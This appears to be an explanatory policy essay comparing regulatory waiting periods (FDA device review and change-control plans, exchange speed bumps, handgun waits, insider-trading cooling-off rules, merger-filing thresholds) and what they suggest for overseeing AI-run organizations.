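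The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 on more than 50,000 devices that makers had listed with the FDA. About 67% were exempt from advance review, 31% had come through 510(k) and only 1% through premarket approval. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024.

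| Route | FDA's goal, in days of agency time | AI devices authorized in 2024 | Median time from submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 90 | 159 (94.6%) | 151 days |
| De Novo | 150 | 9 (5.4%) | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | 180, or 320 with an outside panel | 0 | – |

The medians are longer than the goals partly because the FDA stops its clock while it waits for a maker to answer questions. A company that answered at once would save much of that time, as it would with a second request in a merger.

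The 510(k) route also weakens the link between waiting and evidence. Each new device can serve as the comparison for the next, and about a third of the earlier devices that makers cited in 2024 did not use machine learning. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both a device's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it correctly identified) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared). The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders often cannot tell how well an authorized device works.

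### Clearing future changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices can improve them every few weeks by retraining them on new data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. The agency has acknowledged that such requirements may not always match the rapid pace of development. In December 2022 Congress allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The maker may then carry out the changes in the plan without another submission.

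The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance covers all three routes and sets out when a change still needs a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm alert by Brown and Szewczyk (2025). A plan's three parts list the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The maker must set the pass marks for the tests before making the changes.

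The FDA worked through several invented cases in its 2024 version of the guidance. In one, a company makes intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The company's plan requires a significant fall in false alarms, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original version's. If the original caught 90% of real emergencies and the margin were 3 percentage points, the company would have to show with statistical confidence that the new version caught more than 87%. If the new version passes, the company updates the label, tells users, records the change and releases the new version.

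If the retrained software can also predict that a patient will become unstable, the maker may not add this claim under the plan, even if the predictions are good, because the plan contains no method for testing them. The maker must file a new submission. A company that makes a skin-lesion program for doctors must also file one if it wants to offer the program directly to patients. A change on the list can also fall outside the plan if the maker does not test it in the agreed way. In another FDA example, a maker of ventilator software has to measure its results against a different reference standard from the one in its plan, so it loses the right to skip review. Selling a device after departing from the plan is generally illegal, and the FDA may seize the product or ask a court for an injunction.

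Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis from chest scans, has used such a plan. The first version used only the scans. The second adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity when available. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the plan only required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse, and it passed easily. Some of the researchers work for the device's maker.

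The test used scans from patients whose data had been collected between 2005 and 2018, so nobody had to recruit new patients or follow them for years. This removes the delay that makes drug trials hard to speed up. A developer with capable AI systems could build and test hundreds of versions against the same stored scans, and some would pass by luck. A version that is exactly 10 points worse has a 5% chance of passing the Fibresolve test. With 14 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51% if the tests are independent. This is only a rough guide, because tests on the same patients would not be fully independent. Regulators would still need to limit how often a developer can reuse a test set or require fresh patients. The Fibresolve researchers describe only one planned change.

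Small losses could also build up over many updates. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the last, three updates could cut sensitivity by 30 points. The plan for Fibresolve guards against this by requiring every version to meet the minimum sensitivity and specificity set for the original device. In the intensive-care example, every version is compared with the original software.

Few makers used these plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them for 28 of the 168 devices from 2024, or 16.7%. American makers had plans for 24% of their devices, and foreign makers for 11%. Many of these devices entered review before the FDA finished its guidance that December, so later figures may well be higher.

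The FDA will also consider plans that let software change itself, even continuously, and suggests that makers set firm limits on what it may change. The device could then change many times a day within those limits with no wait. A maker that wants to widen the limits will generally have to file a new submission and wait for the FDA to authorize the revised plan.

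## Exchange speed bumps: delays of microseconds

Some stock exchanges use speed bumps, which delay orders by less than a thousandth of a second, to stop the fastest traders from profiting at the expense of slower ones. Merger and drug laws hold companies back for weeks or years while officials study their plans, but nobody reviews the orders during a speed bump.

The best-known speed bump belongs to the Investors Exchange (IEX), which introduced it in 2013 on a private trading venue and became a US stock exchange in 2016. The delay lasts 350 microseconds, or about a third of a millisecond.

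### Latency arbitrage and pegged orders

A trader willing to wait can post a limit order on an exchange, naming the worst price they will accept. The highest posted price to buy is the best bid, and the lowest posted price to sell is the best offer. To trade immediately, a trader accepts one of these two prices. Market makers are firms that post bids and offers all day and earn the gap between them, known as the spread.

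U.S. stock exchanges are in different buildings, so news of a price change at one takes time to reach the others. *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, puts the travel time between the exchanges' New Jersey data centers at 185 to 341 microseconds. Until the news arrives, orders on the other exchanges have stale prices, and fast traders can profit from them through latency arbitrage. The D.C. Circuit (2022), another appeals court, quoted the example of a stock whose price is moving from $10.00 to $10.01. A fast trader buys at $10.00 from an investor who can't update an order in time, and sells at $10.01.

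The profit on each share is tiny, but the races are frequent. Zhu's *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System* describes a study by Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill of 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. FTSE 100 stocks had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they made up about 20% of trading volume. Three firms accounted for more than half of all wins and losses.

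Market makers that expect to lose such races protect themselves by widening their spreads, which makes trading more expensive for everyone. Shkilko and Sokolov, whom Zhu also cites, found that trading costs fell when storms disrupted the microwave links that only the fastest firms used. This is some evidence that the speed advantage itself raises trading costs.

The race for speed also wastes money. Trading firms lay straighter cables and build microwave towers to learn within a microsecond what everyone would know for free a millisecond later. Mannix (2016), in *Finding*, compares the race to a fishery with a short season, where crews buy ever faster boats to catch the same fish.

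A pegged order can give an investor some protection, because the exchange changes its price automatically when the best bid or offer in the market changes. A midpoint peg, for example, stays halfway between the two. Exchanges usually hide pegged orders from other traders and place them behind visible orders at the same price. But an exchange can't reprice a pegged order until it learns that the market has moved, and a fast trader's order may arrive first.

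### Why the IEX delay works

IEX sends every incoming order through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. According to *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2019), IEX delays outgoing messages by the same amount. Price data from other exchanges and IEX's own changes to pegged orders bypass the coil.

Suppose a pension fund has a midpoint peg at IEX to sell shares. The best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, so the fund's price is $10.01. Both prices then rise by two cents on another exchange, and the fund's price should become $10.03. A fast trader's order to buy at $10.01 reaches IEX 190 microseconds after the change. IEX has a slightly slower connection and needs time to process the change, so it can't reprice the fund's order until 250 microseconds after it. These times are invented to illustrate what the coil does.

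| Microseconds after the price change | No delay | Orders and repricing both delayed | Only orders delayed (IEX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast trader's order can trade | 190 | 540 | 540 |
| IEX reprices the fund's order | 250 | 600 | 250 |
| Result | Fund sells at $10.01 | Fund sells at $10.01 | No sale at $10.01 |

Delaying both processes still leaves the fast trader 60 microseconds ahead. Aldrich and Friedman point out that a delay alone doesn't protect slow traders, because messages still arrive in the same order. The fund is safe at IEX because the exchange's repricing skips the delay. The delay only has to be longer than the fast trader's lead, and IEX's 350 microseconds is slightly more than the longest travel time between the New Jersey data centers.

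IEX also tries to reprice some orders before the market moves. Its software compares quotes on other exchanges and turns on a signal when it calculates that a price is about to change. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, let IEX use this signal to protect publicly displayed orders through an order type called D-Limit. In IEX's data, 24% of its trading happened while the signal was on, although it was on for only 0.007% of the day, or less than two seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day. The D.C. Circuit thought only traders with exceptional technology could aim their orders at such short moments.

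An investor who uses a pegged order may have to wait for somebody to trade with. In Aldrich and Friedman's mathematical model, a delay that protects pegged orders brings trade prices closer to a stock's true value, but it also leads more investors to use these orders, which usually lengthens the queue.

### Symmetric, asymmetric and randomized delays

A symmetric speed bump delays all orders equally, while an asymmetric one delays only some, usually so that market makers can cancel or change their quotes before a fast trader accepts them. Zhu calls the IEX design symmetric because every trader's messages go through the coil. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, call it asymmetric in practice because IEX reprices pegged orders without delay. Their label fits better because the protection depends on that exemption.

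Other exchanges have used longer delays. TSX Alpha in Canada introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in September 2015 and exempted sufficiently large limit orders that added to the supply of posted orders. Eurex in Germany introduced delays of 1 or 3 milliseconds for some stock options in 2019.

A random delay makes the outcome of a race depend more on chance. Suppose two traders want the same stale order, one is 10 microseconds ahead, and the exchange delays each order by a separate random amount between 1 and 3 milliseconds. The faster trader wins only about 50.5% of the time. But if one trader could send ten copies of an order and a rival sent only one at the same moment, the first trader would win about 91% of the time. An exchange that randomizes its delay therefore has to limit duplicate orders, or traders will compete by sending more copies.

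Speed bumps might also discourage firms from buying faster technology. Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that in a laboratory experiment by Khapko and Zoican, participants spent 20% less on speed when market makers could cancel orders without delay. A symmetric delay did not change their spending, and whether delays were fixed or random made no significant difference. In the mathematical model in *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021), however, a longer delay can increase traders' demand for speed.

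### The legal fight over IEX

When IEX applied to become a full exchange, the main dispute was over the meaning of "immediate". American stock exchanges generally may not carry out a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange, so they often have to send the order there. This "trade-through" rule protects only quotes that traders can access immediately. If IEX's quotes qualified, traders who disliked its delay would often have their orders sent through it anyway.

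The SEC approved the application in June 2016 and decided that delays of less than one millisecond still count as immediate. That limit is almost three times the IEX delay, according to IR Impact's *IEX wins full exchange status* (2016). The finance professor Charles Jones had warned the SEC that such a delay was far from trivial and could make trading harder.

The SEC was stricter with Cboe, which wanted to add a delay similar to IEX's to its EDGA exchange, but more than 11 times as long, at four milliseconds. Market makers could have canceled orders without waiting. In February 2020 the SEC rejected the plan as discriminatory and said Cboe had not provided enough evidence that it would help the market by curbing ultrafast trading.

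The SEC approved D-Limit later that year, and Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-speed trading firm, sued. The D.C. Circuit upheld the approval in 2022, accepting the SEC's view that latency arbitrage harms the market and works more like a "surcharge" on other participants than like a trade.

IEX then proposed an exchange for options, contracts that give their holders the right to buy or sell something at a set price. American exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but around 1.5 million stock options. When one stock's price changes, a market maker may need to update hundreds or thousands of option prices. Market makers can choose to have IEX cancel or reprice a quote while incoming orders are still in the coil if its software detects that the quote is about to become unprofitable for them.

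The SEC approved the options exchange in September 2025, and Citadel sued again. Its lawyer told the court that the rule favored "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Citadel also objected that the protection was one-sided. IEX steps in when an old price would hurt the market maker but lets the trade go ahead when the old price would help it.

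The Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. Judge Rosenbaum reasoned that market makers must post quotes continuously and take on risks that other traders don't, and that everyone benefits if market makers can safely offer better prices. She also relied on IEX's estimate that the protection would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For certain options, the figure could reach 0.2%, or about 47 seconds.

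The evidence was thinner than in the 2022 case because the options exchange was not yet running and had no trades to analyze. The SEC relied mainly on its experience with stocks and on letters from the industry. Five market makers wrote that latency arbitrage was a common and costly problem, and one said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) noted that the letters the court cited came from Citadel's smaller rivals, which had an interest in the outcome. Citadel, which handles about 30% of American trading in stock options, had an interest too. The court found that the SEC acted reasonably, which is a lower standard than proof that the design will help investors.

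IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the company that clears its trades. By then, IEX handled more than 4% of American stock trading.

The argument about what counts as immediate may soon matter much less for stocks. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports that the SEC proposed in June 2026 to abolish the trade-through rule, which the agency's chairman called "a grave misstep". If the SEC abolishes the rule, traders who dislike the IEX delay will find it easier to ignore IEX's stock quotes. Options have a separate rule on sending orders to the best price.

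### Do speed bumps make trading cheaper?

The best evidence on IEX comes from its 2016 conversion to an exchange, when it moved stocks over in alphabetical order by trading symbol. Because a stock's symbol has little to do with how it trades, researchers could fairly compare the stocks that had moved with those still waiting. Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, made this comparison in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018) and found that trading costs fell on average. But IEX contributed no more to price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect new information, than it had as a private venue, according to Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality*.

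Zhu studied the same rollout using daily records of trades and quotes, and found that trading became easier and prices reflected information better, both at IEX and across the market. The improvement was larger for volatile stocks and on exchanges close to IEX. These results support Hu's, but they come from the same event. IEX had been using the coil since 2013, so both studies measure what happened when a delayed venue joined the national system and can't isolate the effect of the delay.

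NYSE American's near-copy of the design gives more reason for caution. The exchange adopted a 350-microsecond delay in 2017, and Zhu found no significant change in trading conditions there or on other exchanges. The exchange's designated market makers, which have agreed to support trading in particular stocks, benefited most. IEX had warned that its design might not work for an exchange in a different place.

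Research on TSX Alpha is divided. Zhu reports that Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017) found that fast market makers gained at the expense of others and that conditions across the Canadian market got worse. Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that Anderson and colleagues (2022) found little change or a slight improvement. Alpha changed its fees on the same day that it introduced the delay, and set a minimum size for orders that could skip it, so it is unclear from either study which change caused the results.

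France's financial regulator found that after Eurex introduced its delay, spreads on French stock options fell at both Eurex and its rival Euronext. Some theorists expect a delay at one exchange to drive fast traders to others and make trading at those exchanges more expensive, but this did not happen here. For options that traded only on Eurex, however, the advertised spread narrowed, but the spread that traders actually paid did not change significantly.

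Traders may also find a way around the delay. Brown and Yang studied Betfair, a betting exchange that delays bets on horse races. They found that the delay protected slower bettors, but that fast ones developed strategies to get around it.

Aramian and Comerton-Forde conclude that speed bumps usually improve trading on the exchange that adopts them, but that nobody yet knows whether they help the market as a whole. Most of the exchanges studied are small, and the effects could be quite different if every large exchange added a delay. Large exchanges have little reason to add one, because high-speed firms bring them much of their business.

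The London-based exchange Aquis went further in 2016, when it barred firms that trade with their own money from accepting posted quotes, which amounts to an infinite delay on those orders. According to a study by Qu (2023) that Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite, spreads at Aquis fell by 11% and other exchanges did not suffer.

### Batch auctions

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim have proposed a different remedy, frequent batch auctions. Exchanges normally handle orders one at a time, so even a microsecond's lead can decide who gets a trade. Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then carry out all possible trades at a single price. An order that arrived early in the interval would have no advantage over one that arrived late.

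With an auction every tenth of a second, the fast trader in the earlier example would rarely gain from a 60-microsecond lead. The lead would matter only if the fast trader's order arrived just before the auction closed and IEX's repricing came just after. If price changes arrive at random, this would happen about 0.06% of the time. Even then, other fast traders would probably want the same shares, and their competing bids should push the price close to $10.03, so the pension fund would get most of the gain.

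A batch auction needs neither an exemption for the exchange's own repricing nor software that predicts price changes. But it would alter trading much more than a coil of cable does. An interval of a tenth of a second is 100 times the limit that the SEC set in 2016, so quotes at such an exchange might not count as immediate. Prices on ordinary exchanges would also keep moving while traders waited for the next auction. Mannix thought regulators should allow fixed delays, random delays and batch auctions, and let competition show which are useful.

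### Who reviews what, and when

A 30-day merger wait is about 7 billion times as long as IEX's 350-microsecond delay. No official could learn that an order existed during that delay, let alone judge whether it was lawful. The delay is long enough only because the remedy is already known (change the price) and software can apply it without human approval.

In effect, IEX needs pre-clearance for the formula it uses to decide when to reprice an option, but nobody has to approve the trades. The formula is in the exchange's rulebook, and IEX can't change it without filing a proposal with the SEC. The SEC considered the options proposal for about eight months, during which IEX amended it three times, and the court ruled eight months after the approval.

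Regulators could use the same arrangement for an AI-run organization. They would approve an automated check in advance, then briefly delay the organization's acts but not the check. This could stop harmful acts that software can recognize, such as a payment above an agreed limit. It would not help with a merger or a new drug, where people need time to gather evidence and argue. The arrangement would also work only if the organization had no other way to act, whereas traders can avoid the IEX coil by using another exchange.

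## Cooling-off periods

Some laws make people wait before acting even though nobody will review their plans. The wait is meant to let a mood pass, let secret information become public, or give other people time to prepare. The best-known evidence that waiting alone can change behavior comes from American laws that make buyers wait a few days before collecting a handgun.

### Handgun waiting periods

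Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. Over that period, 44 states (counting Washington, D.C.) had a wait at some point, typically of two to seven days. The researchers compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes in other states, adjusting for income, poverty, alcohol consumption and age. They found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 deaths a year in an average state.

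States might adopt a wait because of local crime trends, which would distort this comparison. The federal Brady Act offered a cleaner test. It required a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998, but only 19 states had to introduce one, because the others already had a wait or could check buyers' backgrounds instantly. The estimated fall in gun homicides was again 17%. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so would-be killers apparently did not switch weapons.

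Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11% in the long comparison and by 6% in the Brady one. The result from the long comparison was less reliable because it disappeared when the researchers allowed each state its own underlying trend.

Police used the five-day Brady wait to check the buyer. Luca and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the wait and the check statistically, which is possible because some states had a check without a wait. An earlier study of the Brady Act, by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook, found no clear fall in homicides. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently and argue that their version is more accurate, but a result that depends on such choices should be treated with some caution.

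Later estimates are much smaller. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, the estimated gun homicide rate from the fifth year of a waiting-period law was 99% of what it would otherwise have been. The 95% interval was 87 to 114%, which excludes a 17% fall (to 83%). For all gun deaths, the estimate was 95%, with an 86% probability that waits reduce deaths at all. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence as stronger for suicides than for homicides, the reverse of what Luca and colleagues found. A literature review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* also found "moderate evidence" that waits reduce gun suicides. Short waits probably save some lives, but the 17% figure may well be too high.

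### Do organizations have passing impulses?

Luca and colleagues attribute their result to anger and suicidal feelings often passing quickly. They cite a study in which domestic violence rose by 10% after the local football team unexpectedly lost. Someone who wants a gun that evening may no longer want it five days later. The wait would do little to stop a person who had planned a killing for weeks.

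Companies rarely make large decisions on impulse. A merger or factory closure usually takes weeks of meetings in which people can object. But companies also face short-lived pressures, such as a bidding contest or the end of a financial quarter, and a mandatory waiting period could outlast them.

An AI-run organization might act on something closer to an impulse if it responded to a brief fault, such as a corrupted price feed. A waiting period would then help only if somebody rechecked the decision with fresh data. If the same system reconsidered the same inputs three days later, it would probably reach the same answer. Studies of handgun waiting periods can't settle this because they concern individuals.

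A waiting period can also restrain people who act calmly, if their advantage comes from information that will soon be public. American rules on executives' share sales use one this way.

### How executives misused trading plans

Executives often receive much of their pay in shares and want to sell some, but they may not trade while they know important information that the public doesn't. In 2000 the SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1, which lets them arrange sales in advance. An executive with no inside information signs a plan that fixes the amounts, prices and dates, or gives a formula for them. The executive can then use the plan as a defense against an insider trading charge, even if they learn something important before the sales.

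The original rule required no delay between signing a trading plan and selling shares under it. The SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022) describes executives who began selling soon after signing, sometimes on the same day, and others who signed several overlapping plans and canceled the sales that no longer suited them.

Evidence of a problem appeared long before the SEC acted. Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that sales under plans tended to follow good company performance and precede bad. Executives with plans also did better on their sales than colleagues without plans. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, cite a Wall Street Journal analysis in which about a fifth of insiders' sales came within 60 days of signing a plan, and those sellers made $500 million more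 than if they had waited three months. Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), however, found that sales under plans were generally less opportunistic than sales outside them.

### The 90 to 120 day wait

Since February 2023, directors and officers who sign a Rule 10b5‑1 trading plan have had to wait at least 90 days before the first trade. If by then the company has not published its results for the quarter in which they signed, they must wait until two business days after it does, but no more than 120 days in total. Other employees wait 30 days, according to Mondaq's *Rule 10b5‑1 Trading Plans*.

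Suppose an officer signs a plan on 15 January and the company publishes its first-quarter results on Tuesday 5 May. The 90 days end on 15 April, but the officer has to wait until 7 May, 112 days after signing. By then, investors should know most of what the officer knew in January.

Nobody has to approve the plan. An officer who sells too early loses the plan's legal protection but has not necessarily broken the law. Officers may sell without a plan or this wait, as long as they have no inside information at the time.

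A cooling-off period fails if the inside information stays secret for longer than the wait. In January 2026 New York's attorney general sued the former chief executive of a biotechnology company over shares he sold in early 2021. According to Mondaq's *Prosecuting Like Its 2007?*, the complaint alleges that he learned of possible contamination in the production of a COVID-19 vaccine in October 2020 and then set up a plan to sell shares. The plan had its own 60-day wait, and he sold millions of dollars of shares when it ended in January. The company disclosed some of the problems in February.

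A change in company reporting could weaken the current rule in the same way. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies publish results twice a year instead of quarterly. Bloomberg Government's *Insider Trading Anxiety Muddles SEC's Semiannual Reporting Push* (2026) reported that the SEC warned in the proposal that this could increase investors' worries about insider trading and raise questions about how long executives should stop trading. If the officer's company next published results in mid-August, the 120-day maximum would let the officer start selling on 15 May, three months earlier. The SEC would need to raise that maximum to keep the wait tied to the results.

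### What changed after the reform

Kim and colleagues examined 174,634 sales by directors and officers from 2021 to 2024. Among sales under trading plans with a known signing date, the share made within 90 days of signing fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Most of those early sales seem to have moved to between 90 and 120 days after signing, soon after the cooling-off period ended.

The researchers also measured how share prices moved after the sales. If prices regularly fall relative to the market after executives sell, the executives probably knew something other investors didn't. After the reform, the average return relative to the market in the 30 days following a plan sale was 1.9 percentage points higher, so sellers avoided smaller losses. Plan sales shortly before disappointing earnings also became less common.

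The share of executives' sales made under plans fell only from 52.5% to 50.3%, so executives did not abandon plans in large numbers. But those who had previously sold soon after signing a plan cut back more than others, and their sales outside plans still showed signs of inside knowledge. The reform may also have had a drawback. Share prices became slightly less efficient at the companies it affected most, perhaps because investors could now learn less from executives' sales.

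*Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025) reached a less favorable conclusion from 158,000 sales. It agrees that the reform closed the loopholes and that early sales had been unusually profitable before it, but finds that executives' returns relative to the market did not decline overall. It suggests that some executives had already been showing restraint, while others shifted their opportunistic sales to just within the new rule's limits. The sales that Kim and colleagues found just after day 90 fit that explanation, though an honest seller who needs cash would also sell as soon as possible.

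The studies are hard to reconcile, partly because share prices fell sharply in 2022 and then recovered. Kim and colleagues still found higher returns after plan sales when they excluded 2022, but their result on disappointing earnings weakened. In March 2023 prosecutors also announced the first criminal case over sales under such a plan, against Terren Peizer, the head of the health company Ontrak. The case may have frightened other executives.

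*Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) adds that companies were tightening their own rules at the same time. Many already required their lawyers to approve each plan and banned trading around quarterly results. In November 2022 one law firm was advising clients to adopt cooling-off periods before the SEC required them. The improvement was concentrated at companies with weak controls, which could mean that the new rule constrained their executives or that these companies had the most room to improve their own controls. The fall in early sales is strong evidence that the wait changed when executives sell, but it is less clear how much it reduced their advantage over other investors.

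### Why executives may not run many plans at once

A wait is much less useful if people can start it before they need it. Suppose an officer wants to sell 10,000 shares at the best moment, and every plan has a 120-day wait. Without a limit on overlapping plans, she could sign a new plan every week, each to sell all 10,000 shares on the day its wait ended. After four months, a plan would come due each week. She would cancel it if she expected the price to hold or rise, and let it run if she knew bad news was coming.

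Suppose she learns that the company will announce bad news in 14 days and that the share price will then drop from $50 to $40. If she signed her first plan that day, she would sell at about $40. But if she has been signing a plan every week, one comes due before the announcement, and she saves $100,000 by selling at $50. She had no inside information when she signed that plan months earlier.

| A new plan starts | Plans waiting at once | Longest wait for a plan to come due | Chance that one comes due within 14 days |
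|---|---|---|---|
| Every 120 days | 1 | 120 days | 12% |
| Every 30 days | 4 | 30 days | 47% |
| Every 7 days | About 17 | 7 days | 100% |
| Every day | 120 | 1 day | 100% |

Each plan still has a 120-day wait, but the officer can act on new information within a week. Any fixed wait has this weakness if an organization can start it early, repeat it easily and cancel without penalty. Signing and canceling dozens of plans would take a person some effort, but software could do it at almost no cost.

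The 2022 reform therefore bars executives from having overlapping plans, with limited exceptions. An executive may have a second plan only if its trades can't begin until the first plan has finished. If the executive cancels the first plan early, trades under the second can't begin until a full cooling-off period has passed since the cancellation, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. Executives may also use only one single-trade plan in any 12 months. These limits put the officer in the first row of the table.

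An executive with only one trading plan can still cancel it when good news is coming. Kim and colleagues found 311 cancellations between June 2023 and June 2025, and share prices tended to rise afterward. Companies disclosed the cancellations an average of 82 days after they happened. The rule requires executives to act in good faith for the whole life of a plan, but it is harder to prove why someone canceled a plan than to count how many they had.

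### The right to cancel a purchase

Consumer law often puts the wait after the agreement. Under an FTC rule, people who buy from a door-to-door seller generally have three business days to cancel. Businesses subject to such rules reported that customers rarely canceled when the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed them for *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014). Only five of the businesses lost more than 10% of their customers this way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). Businesses that explained the right aloud as well as in writing were more than twice as likely to see cancellations, but cancellations were still rare.

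The right to cancel may benefit buyers even if few use it. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers may offer better deals because customers can back out. But many buyers discover a problem only after the three days have passed, and others do nothing. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes Australian research in which customers with a cooling-off period kept their purchase even when an alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

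This suggests that a waiting period works better when the action lapses unless someone confirms it. A handgun buyer has to come back for the gun, while a doorstep sale stands unless the buyer cancels it. A cooling-off rule for organizations could follow the handgun example and require a new decision at the end of the wait, preferably from someone who did not make the first one.

### Notice that gives other people time

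Other waiting periods are meant to help the people an act will affect. In the United States, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. During that time, workers can look for jobs and local agencies can arrange retraining. No official decides whether the layoff is justified. An employer that gives no notice can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, so a rich company can choose to pay that amount and dismiss people without warning.

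The Railway Labor Act of 1926, which also covers airlines, makes employers and unions wait before a lockout or strike. A side that wants to change pay or working conditions must give 30 days' notice. If talks fail, federal mediators can keep the parties negotiating with no fixed time limit. Once the mediators give up and either side refuses arbitration, a 30-day cooling-off period begins. The president can then appoint an emergency board, which normally has 30 days to investigate and recommend nonbinding terms. After that, the parties must wait another 30 days before a strike or lockout can start.

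In 2022 these waits gave the government time to prevent a national freight rail strike. President Biden appointed a board in July, and negotiators reached a tentative deal in September, a day before the last wait ended. Members of several unions later voted against it, but the unions agreed not to strike until December, and Congress imposed the deal within days of Biden's request. The statutory waits would have been no less useful if the negotiators had worked faster, because railroad customers and Congress also needed the time.

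## Staying below the size that triggers review

A waiting period delays only deals that companies must report. In the United States, the 2026 reporting minimum of $133.9 million exempts most deals, and companies can usually close these on the day they sign. The antitrust agencies may still challenge an exempt deal if they find out about it.

For many young companies the threshold is much higher. A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million generally needs a filing only if the smaller party has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the larger has about ten times as much. Above $535.5 million the size of the parties no longer matters, according to Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update* (2026). A start-up with a promising drug or program may have almost no sales, and its books usually leave out the value of its own inventions. A large company could therefore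 buy it for $500 million without telling the agencies.

In 2000, Congress set the two main thresholds at $50 million and $200 million. They now follow the gross national product, so they rise every year except in recessions (Foley & Lardner, *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment*, 2026).

### What happened when Congress raised the threshold

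Before that law took effect in 2001, the minimum was about $15 million. The change cut the number of filings by 70%. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the change to test whether companies merge differently when they don't have to tell the agencies. He compared deals worth $15 million to $50 million, which had just become exempt, with larger deals that companies still had to report. Within each group, he separated mergers between companies in the same industry from the rest.

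Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and same-industry mergers among them rose sharply compared with other mergers. Nothing similar happened among the larger deals, so a general merger boom can't explain the rise. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019), the exemption concentrated more than $50 billion of American output over ten years.

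Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but disputes that Wollmann's study shows any harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are very broad. Stapp cites a study of price-fixing cases, 19 of which involved industries that were supposed to match real markets well. In 16 of those, the industry was at least ten times too large. Companies might also have turned to small deals to avoid paperwork, or because they feared that the agencies would wrongly block a harmless merger.

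The paperwork explanation is fairly weak, since cheaper filing should have encouraged all small mergers, not mainly those between firms in the same industry. The fear of mistaken enforcement is harder to dismiss. Wollmann wrote that he could not tell from his results whether the higher threshold did more harm than good.

Wollmann's later work on kidney dialysis does measure harm. Dialysis patients need treatment several times a week, so they use nearby clinics, and two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each can make up the whole local market. *How to Get Away with Merger* covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership from 1996 to 2017, around half of which companies had to report. When a reported purchase would have left a market highly concentrated, the FTC forced a sale in up to 90% of cases. The rate for exempt purchases stayed close to zero, even where one owner ended up with every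 clinic.

After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalization rate rose by 4 points from 64%. Using a model of the industry, Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report every dialysis merger would have produced benefits of $2.1 billion, at a cost to the government of $10 million. The $10 million excludes companies' filing costs, but even at $100,000 for each of the 2,000 or so exempt changes, those would have totaled only $200 million.

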